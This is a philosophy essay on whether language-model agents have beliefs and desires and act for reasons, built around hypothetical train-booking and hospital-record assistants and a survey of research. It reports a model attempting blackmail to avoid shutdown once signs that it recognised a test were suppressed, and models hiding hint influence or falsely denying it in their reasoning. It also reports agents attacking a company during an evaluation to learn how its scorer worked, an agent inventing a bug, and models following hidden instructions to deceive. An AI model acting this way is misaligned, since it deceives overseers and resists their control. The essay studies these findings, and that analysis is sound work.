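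Davidson was also an interpretivist of a kind. Lepore and Ludwig's *Davidson* explains that, for him, understanding people's words is part of making sense of them as rational agents who respond to their surroundings and to one another. But he did not accept that every useful ascription is true. Someone who knew nothing about heat-seeking missiles might explain a missile's path by saying that it wants to destroy an aeroplane. Davidson thought this observer could be justified and still be wrong. The better explanation is that people with that desire designed the missile to move as it does.

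It is harder to explain the agent's booking in this way. Tom wanted to be in Leeds by ten, but he had never heard of the 6.40. The engineers who built the model had never heard of Tom or his contract, and they wrote no rule about choosing trains. A missile's designers don't know which aeroplane it will chase either, but they know how it will respond to heat. The agent's engineers may not know how it will weigh an early start against the risk of a delay, so we cannot easily replace its supposed belief with one of theirs.

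The stronger worry about interpretationism is that the agent's behaviour may not be stable enough. Suppose it books the 6.40 when Tom writes "I must be there by ten" and the 8.05 when he writes "Ten at the latest, please". No desire about deadlines would explain both choices. Goldstein and Levinstein see this kind of stability as the crucial question about language models. They think the behaviour of models in games suggests plans that serve goals, but is not decisive. They also mention that our concepts of belief and desire may not apply determinately to language models, because the models differ so much from the minds we know.

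*AI Wellbeing* discusses a related standard, on which a belief or desire is a set of dispositions. On Robert Stalnaker's version, to desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true, and to believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would tend to satisfy one's desires if it were true. Each definition mentions the other attitude, so we have to work out the agent's beliefs and desires together. For example, booking the 6.40 fits a desire for punctuality and a correct belief about the timetable, but also a desire to make Tom late and a mistaken belief that the 6.40 arrives at noon. Only further choices, such as what the agent does when Tom's deadline changes, can distinguish these explanations.

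Some theories add that beliefs or desires involve dispositions to have conscious experiences. If those theories are right, Tom's agent would face the objection that Skerker and colleagues raised against weapons. But *AI Wellbeing* (2025) finds that almost all the theories it surveys suggest that agents built on language models can have beliefs and desires.

### Which reason the agent acts for

Suppose Tom also asked the agent to save money, and the 6.40 is the cheapest train. The agent now has two candidate reasons for the booking, as Ana had for her visit, and the booking alone does not show which one it acted on.

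*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) describes a test that could help show what a system intends. Experimenters guarantee an outcome in advance, and if the system then behaves differently, they conclude that it intended that outcome. They tried this on OpenAI's GPT-4. When a user thought he was having a heart attack and asked whether to chew some aspirin, GPT-4 told him to call an ambulance and not to treat himself. When he added that an ambulance was already on its way, it told him to chew an aspirin unless he was allergic. By this test, GPT-4 intended its first answer to get an ambulance to him.

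In another example, the experimenters gave GPT-4 the goal of making the user say "banana". When the user asked about breakfast, it posed a riddle about a long yellow fruit. When the user's question already mentioned a banana, it agreed that a banana would be a good choice.

We could test Tom's agent by telling it that his employer will pay the same amount whichever train he takes. If it still books the 6.40, it was probably not acting only to save money. We could then tell it that he may sign the contract at any time on Thursday. If it switches to the 8.05, it was probably trying to meet the deadline.

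Reserve motives can make this test give the wrong result, as they did in Ana's case. An agent that booked the 6.40 to meet the deadline might still book it for the low fare if the deadline were removed. In the ambulance example, GPT-4 may also not be aiming at anything. The extra sentence gives it new information about the situation, and it may have learned that people in that situation receive different advice.

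Interpretationism may also fail to meet the causal part of the desire-belief model. As Goldstein and Levinstein present the view, it does not directly matter whether the system has internal states of a particular kind. But if "the agent wants to meet the deadline" only summarises a pattern in the agent's bookings, it is not clear how this desire could cause any one booking. Davidson thought that the attitudes we identify by interpretation are also physical states with effects. An interpretationist who wants to keep the desire-belief model needs something similar to be true of the agent.

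### States inside the model

A third standard is to look for these causes directly. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) defines beliefs as representations of how things are, and desires as representations of a target to achieve or as rankings of possible states of the world. On these definitions, it finds good reasons to say that many AI systems have both.

Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann argue that even a program trained only to predict text may have a use for beliefs, because accurate beliefs could help it predict better. Similarly, working out how to get from Prague to Toronto pushes people to form accurate beliefs about the world. A model that has to continue "the 6.40 from here reaches Leeds at" will do better if one of its internal states tracks the timetable.

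The best-known evidence that such states can arise comes from an experiment with the board game Othello, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a model on lists of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the rules or the board. The model usually produced legal moves. The researchers then trained a probe, a separate program that uses the model's internal activity to predict whether each of the 64 squares is black, white or empty. The probe was wrong only 1.7% of the time.

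The probe alone does not show that the model represents the board, because the probe might recover the list of moves from the model's activity and compute the board from that list. Researchers therefore alter the activity directly. When they change the part that seems to mark a square as black so that it marks the square as white, the model's next moves change to suit the altered board, which supports the view that the model uses that part. The model also had not simply memorized games. Every game of Othello starts with one of four moves, and a model trained without any games that began with a particular one of these moves played just as well in those games.

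These states resemble beliefs in that they track how things are and affect what the model does. It is less clear that the model has any matching desire. It learned to continue lists of moves, not to win, so it may represent the board without wanting either side to win.

In Tom's agent, we would want to find a state that represents the 6.40 as arriving at 9.15, change it to represent an arrival at 10.45, and see whether the agent books the 5.55. We would also want to find a state that represents Tom's arrival by ten as a target and has similar effects when the agent chooses coaches or taxis. If both states produced the booking in the normal way, the agent would come close to having a primary reason.

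*Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior* criticises attempts to identify attitudes from internal roles alone. In the method it discusses, researchers list the typical functions of a belief, a desire and an intention, then classify an internal state by which list it fits. The paper argues that, in central cases, ecological worries undermine the use of the tools this method relies on. Such worries are usually about whether a result from artificial conditions holds in ordinary ones. For example, altering a state might change a booking in the laboratory even if the state plays no such part when the agent books trains for customers. The evidence for classifying a state therefore has to include its role in ordinary behaviour.

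### Stable preferences

If desires are rankings of outcomes, one way to look for them is to ask a model what it prefers. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) analysed models' choices across many scenarios to see whether a single utility function could fit those choices. A utility function u gives each outcome a number, so that a model prefers x to y exactly when u(x) is greater than u(y). No such function exists if a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x.

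They also asked whether preferences between gambles have what decision theorists call the expected utility property. A gamble that yields x with probability p, and otherwise y, should have the value

p × u(x) + (1 − p) × u(y).

Suppose a model assigns a value of 8 to Tom arriving on time and 2 to him arriving late. A train with a 75% chance of getting him there on time should be worth 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 2 = 6.5. The model should prefer it to a certain outcome worth 6, but not to one worth 7.

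Mazeika and colleagues report that more capable models have more coherent preferences. They conclude that models acquire values that developers did not explicitly program, and that adjusting outward behaviour alone may not be enough to control these systems.

Coherent preferences are some evidence of desire, since a model that preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A would be hard to credit with any desires. Davidson also thought that we can make sense of someone's preferences only if they are largely consistent. But consistent answers do not show that the preferences move the model to act. A model's answers may consistently rank being on time above saving money, and the model may then book the cheap late train, like a person whose wants differ from her values. Consistent answers also do not show whose values they express, since a model that had learned to imitate one sensible person very well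 would give them too.

Some philosophers would reject this evidence because they think a language model's words have no meaning. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have literal meaning only if certain intentions lie behind them, and that language models cannot plausibly have those intentions. If so, a model that prints "I prefer the early train" has not stated a preference. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues instead that a model's sentences can be true or false even though no chain of communication links its names to the people who first used them. But meaningful sentences would not establish that the model has desires, since a printed timetable can also be true or false. Nor would meaningless output show that the model lacks beliefs and desires. Goldstein and Levinstein make the comparison with a person who recites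 French sentences without knowing French. Whether that person has beliefs and desires does not depend on whether the recited sentences mean anything.

### Motives in an incident report

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face during a test. In its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026), METR concluded that the agents seemed mainly motivated to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

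An interpretationist who accepts this explanation only has to believe that it explains the attack better than its rivals do and that its predictions are true. For example, if OpenAI had shown the agents the scorer's code, they should have lost interest in the attack, whereas agents that wanted the answers should have continued. Someone who identifies desires with internal states also has to believe that the agents had a state that represented understanding the scorer as a goal and helped cause the attack.

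Davidson would accept the explanation as literally true only if the agents had the right history and enough other beliefs and desires. If they lacked these, he could try to replace their supposed motives with the desires of the people who built them, as he did with a missile's supposed desires. But this would not work if, as seems likely, nobody at OpenAI wanted the agents to attack another company.

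## Whether language models take considerations as reasons

Even if a language model has a desire and a belief that cause its action in the right way, it may not take any consideration as a reason for the action. Suppose a hospital's language model assistant has access to patient records, and Paul asks it what is in his neighbour's record. The assistant declines and writes, "I can't share that, because patient records are confidential." Is confidentiality its reason for declining?

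Suppose Paul asks a language model for a patient record, and it declines, writing that the record is confidential. That sentence alone does not show that the model took confidentiality as a reason. A simple filter could detect the words "patient record", block the message and print the same sentence every time. The filter would not be taking anything as a reason, even though the people who installed it had one. A language model might also decline because Paul was rude, or because some detail of his message suggests that someone is testing it. It might still cite confidentiality, since people usually do when they refuse to release a record.

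### What the three accounts require

On Scanlon's account, the assistant must judge that the record's confidentiality counts in favour of declining, and this judgment must move it. If it does, the assistant's behaviour should change when its reasons do, which we can test. If Mrs Hale signs a form that lets Paul see her record, the assistant should release it. If Paul asks whether she takes insulin, "just yes or no", it should still decline, even though he has not mentioned a record. The filter fails both tests. An assistant that passed both would be responding to confidentiality rather than to a phrase, but it might do so without any thought that one thing counts in favour of another.

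Schroeder requires a desire rather than that thought, perhaps a desire that patients' information stay private. The desire must make the record's confidentiality tend to get the assistant's attention when it considers Paul's request, and tend to prompt it to decline. The assistant's reply does not show what got its attention beforehand, so testing this account involves looking inside the model.

Schlosser requires the assistant to be disposed to cite confidentiality when asked to justify declining. The autonomous weapons of 2015 could not meet this condition because they could not talk. A language model meets it almost too easily, since it can write a justification for nearly anything. Whether the assistant takes confidentiality as a reason therefore depends mostly on Schlosser's other conditions, especially that its disposition to give this reason helps to explain why confidentiality leads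 it to decline, and that it is aware of confidentiality having this effect.

### Stated reasons and planted hints

Many language models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. To test whether this reasoning is complete, researchers ask a model the same question with and without a planted hint. If the hint changes the answer, they check whether the chain of thought mentions it.

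*Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Turpin and colleagues, 2023) is an early study of this kind. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes one version in which the correct answer came first in every example in the prompt, and the models then tended to choose the first answer. In another version, the prompt attributed an answer to a supposed expert. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that such features influenced the models' answers, though the models did not mention them in their explanations.

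Researchers at Anthropic tested models trained to reason at length in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). According to Young, they added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it. Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025) found that, on a different test, DeepSeek-R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model not trained to reason at length. So this training may make a model's explanations more complete, though still far from reliable.

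Young tested Anthropic's six kinds of hint on 12 models that anyone can download, using 498 questions and 41,832 runs. The hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The models acknowledged the hint in between 39.7% (Seed-1.6-Flash) and 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning but only 28.6% of their final answers, so Paul would miss most acknowledgements if he saw only the answer. The exact rates are uncertain, since three ways of classifying the same cases gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

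We could run a similar experiment on the hospital's assistant by adding a line to its instructions saying that staff give high ratings to refusals. Suppose the assistant declines Paul's request with this line and releases the record without it. The line then made the difference, so an explanation that mentions only confidentiality is incomplete. But the assistant may still have declined because of confidentiality, if the line made it look harder for objections and that was the one it found. Similarly, the shoppers in the stocking study might have judged quality even though position affected the order in which they compared the pairs. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) also argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

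A model might also leave out a hint because the hint explains its answer without justifying it. Schlosser's condition concerns what the assistant would offer as a justification, and few people would justify withholding a record by saying that staff like refusals. So if the assistant doesn't mention the hint, that is weak evidence that it does not take confidentiality as a reason.

A more direct test is to change the reason the model gives. Young describes work by Lanham and colleagues, who cut Claude models' reasoning short or inserted mistakes into it. The effect on the models' answers varied considerably between tasks. We could replace the assistant's sentence about confidentiality with "Mrs Hale has agreed to this". If the assistant still declined, the written sentence probably did not produce the refusal, though an unwritten representation of confidentiality might have.

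*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases that are harder to excuse, in which models wrote "I don't see any hints in this question" while demonstrably using one. The problem also arises without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) tests models on ordinary questions, for example by checking whether a model gives the same answer to two contradictory questions and supports each answer with different reasoning. It finds that models trained to reason do better but are still not entirely faithful.

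None of these rates measures how often an assistant that says "confidential" declines for that reason. Most come from cases where researchers had planted a rival influence and already knew it had worked.

### Whether models know what moves them

Schlosser's awareness condition requires only that the assistant be aware that the thought of confidentiality draws it towards declining. The assistant does not need a theory of how its computations work.

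*Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (2025) starts from an equally modest definition, on which a system introspects if it represents its own current states in a way that lets it use that information to control its behavior. Introspection is hard to distinguish from a good guess. A model is trained on a great deal of text about language models, so it might correctly say why it declined a request even with no access to its own states.

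Binder and colleagues tried to exclude such guessing by training one model to predict its own behaviour in hypothetical situations and a second on records of the first's behaviour. The first still predicted its own behaviour better than the second did, which suggests that it had information an observer lacked. Song and colleagues got a less favourable result when they asked models whether sentences were grammatical. A model's judgments matched its own probabilities for those sentences no better than they matched other models' probabilities. *Agentic Large Language Models* describes both studies and calls the overall evidence mixed.

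In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2026) planted a known concept in a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything. Some models could sometimes detect the concept and name it correctly, and Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 generally did best. Because the researchers knew what they had planted, they could tell a correct report from an invented one. But Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

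Noticing a planted concept is still different from noticing that a consideration inclines one to act. Binder's method comes closer to what Schlosser requires. We could ask the assistant whether it would release the record if Mrs Hale had signed a form, then request the record in a new conversation with a signed form attached. If the assistant predicted its own choices better than a second model trained on those choices, it would seem to know something about its own dispositions. But this would not show that it was aware of being moved by confidentiality when it answered Paul.

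### Salience inside the model

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) developed the "Jacobian lens", a method for seeing which concepts a model is ready to put into words. For each item in the model's vocabulary, usually a word or part of one, they found a pattern of internal activity that makes the model more likely to write that item, now or later. They averaged this effect over a thousand texts to separate a general readiness to write the word from the word's role in any one text. The lens lists the words whose patterns are most active at a given point.

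In one example, a user mentions taking 8,000 mg of Tylenol and says the pain has gone. While the model is reading the message, the lens shows "unsafe" and "dangerous". With a dose of 1,000 mg, the lens shows "safe". This looks like salience, since the danger is prominent before the model has written anything. We could similarly look for "confidential" or "private" while the assistant reads Paul's request.

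Schroeder also requires the salient consideration to prompt the action. Gurnee and colleagues tested the influence of active concepts by exchanging one for another. When a model read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the concept "spider" was active and the model answered 8. When the researchers replaced that concept with "ant", it answered 6. In another experiment, they told a model that its last choice had made it happy or sad and asked it to choose again. The lens showed words for repeating the choice after "happy" and for switching after "sad", and exchanging the corresponding patterns reversed the model's choice.

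But a representation can be active without affecting the model's output. When a model read a Spanish passage, its representation of "Spanish" was active whatever task it had. Replacing "Spanish" with "French" changed its answer about which language the passage was in, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. So "confidential" could be active in the assistant while something else made it decline.

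A model can also use information that the lens does not show. To break lines at the right width, it must track their length, but no numbers appeared in the lens until someone asked how long a line was. The assistant might likewise have learned to decline requests like Paul's so thoroughly that nothing about confidentiality becomes active. It would then resemble Pete, who locks his door without thinking of burglars. Schroeder would find it hard to say that the assistant declined because of confidentiality, but Schlosser could say so if its disposition to give that reason helped to sustain the habit.

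Researchers can test whether an active consideration matters to a refusal by suppressing it. Gurnee and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 this way in a fictional scenario. The model, acting as an assistant with access to a company's email, learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. It never attempted blackmail in 180 runs, but words such as "fake" and "fictional" were active as it read the emails. When the researchers suppressed these and related words, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. In most of the other runs it still declined, often arguing that blackmail was wrong whatever its situation.

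So recognising the test contributed to the model's good behaviour but was usually not necessary for it. The result does not show which consideration the model acted on in the original runs. It might have acted on both, or its objection to blackmail might have affected its behaviour only when it no longer recognised the test.

The lens helps Schroeder's account more than Scanlon's. Gurnee and colleagues point out that it produces a list of concepts but does not show how the model combines them. If "record", "confidential" and "decline" were all active, we could not tell whether the assistant represented confidentiality as counting in favour of declining. The lens also picks up only concepts that match single items in the vocabulary, so it might miss a consideration that takes a phrase to express.

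### Changing what a model would say

Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues bears on Schlosser's causal condition, although they did not design it to test that condition. They interrupted Claude Haiku 4.5 during various tasks with questions such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?" They then trained it to answer with reflections based on ethical principles. The training covered only these reflections, not how to do the tasks.

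They then tested the model without asking it to reflect. In one test, the model had to report on work in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and invented one. On a scale from 0 (admitting this) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), its average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07 after training. Training also made words such as "ethical" and "honestly" more active in the model while it read the task. When the researchers suppressed these words, the score rose to 0.22, though suppressing them in the model before training made no difference. In a test with hidden instructions to deceive a user, training reduced the score from 0.38 to 0.05, and suppression raised it only to 0.23.

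The researchers changed what the model would say if someone asked it to reflect, and its behaviour changed even when nobody asked. This is roughly what we would expect if a disposition to give a reason can shape action. But the training may have changed some deeper state that affects both what the model says and what it does, just as Ana's concern for her aunt could explain both her answer and her bus journey. The words they suppressed were also very general. To test Schlosser's condition on the assistant, we would need to change its disposition to cite confidentiality specifically and see whether it became more or less willing to release records.

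Another experiment shows how easily a model can justify an option it did not choose. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then made its answer begin with the option it had rejected, and in 88% of cases it went on to argue for that option. The word "BUT" was strongly active just after the forced answer, but the model did not defend its original preference.

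This resembles the choice-blindness experiments, in which people explained why they had chosen a face they had in fact rejected. If someone made the assistant begin its reply with "Here is Mrs Hale's record", it might go on to explain why Paul was entitled to see it. That explanation would not be evidence of what had moved the assistant. But models may not always make this mistake. Lindsey found that some can use their recall of earlier intentions to distinguish their own words from words someone else has inserted.

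### Functional reason-taking and its critics

On a functional reading, to take something as a reason is to have states that play the right functional role. If the thought of confidentiality gets the assistant's attention, makes it decline, and explains what it says when Paul objects, the assistant takes confidentiality as a reason. The experiments suggest that some models have parts of this structure, but no single experiment has found all the parts together for one consideration and one action.

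Butlin, Shiller, Plunkett and Long come close to this reading in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). They say the results might lead us to think that models have relatively advanced forms of agency. Models might use these representations to deliberate about their options and consider whether an intended action meets their principles. But they also say it is not clear that the representations form a unified system. Some could influence arithmetic and others creative writing, through separate routes.

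Critics can reply that producing text about reasons does not amount to taking anything as a reason. If models' words are meaningless, as Hattiangadi and Schoubye hold, then the assistant's sentence is not about anything, and the assistant has not cited confidentiality. It would then fail Schlosser's condition about giving reasons, but something inside it could still play the role Schroeder describes.

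Another criticism is that the assistant may be like Müller's parrot, which squawks "four", in giving the right response without any sense that the situation calls for it. The comparison fits the filter, but it fits less well with an assistant that spots an indirect attempt to learn what is in the record and releases the record when Mrs Hale consents. A critic of that assistant must say what the missing sense would add, other than conscious experience.

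The assistant might also respond to confidentiality only because the hospital wants it to. Suppose the hospital orders it to give Mrs Hale's record to a journalist. If the assistant takes confidentiality itself as a reason, this should still count against releasing the record, even if it obeys, whereas an assistant that takes only the hospital's wishes as a reason has no such reason against releasing it. In *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, Wright and Sparks (2023) argue that machines should respond to normative reasons and assess which aims are good, not just work out people's aims or pursue them efficiently. They are recommending a design and do not claim that existing machines meet it.

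### Whether consciousness is needed

Skerker and colleagues thought that acting for reasons probably requires phenomenal consciousness, or subjective experience. Philosophers distinguish this from access consciousness, which is a state's availability for reasoning, report and the control of action. Gurnee and colleagues claim to have found something functionally similar to access consciousness in language models, but take no position on whether the models have experiences.

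The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, also writing in the external commentary, think that being conscious of something just is having it available in this way, so that a consideration that is salient in the functional sense is also consciously experienced. They still see important differences between a language model and a person, such as the model's lack of a body and of lasting memories of events. Butlin and colleagues accept the results as evidence of access consciousness but remain highly uncertain about phenomenal consciousness, which might require living cells or a body that the system regulates.

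Neither Scanlon's account nor Schroeder's clearly requires a language model or a weapon to be phenomenally conscious in order to act for a reason. Schlosser requires awareness when someone takes a consideration as a reason in practical reasoning, but he also holds that people acting from habit can act for a reason they are merely disposed to give. An assistant without experiences might act for a reason in this second way.

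Someone who thinks that consciousness is necessary therefore has to defend a further condition. They might say that nothing can take Mrs Hale's privacy as a reason unless it can understand why privacy matters to her, and that only a creature with feelings can understand this. But a new clerk might refuse Paul because the record is confidential, without having considered why hospitals keep records confidential. A defender of this condition can answer that the clerk has been embarrassed and has had secrets, so he could understand if someone explained it. The functionalist will then ask why the clerk's ability to understand something he has never considered should affect his reason for refusing Paul today.
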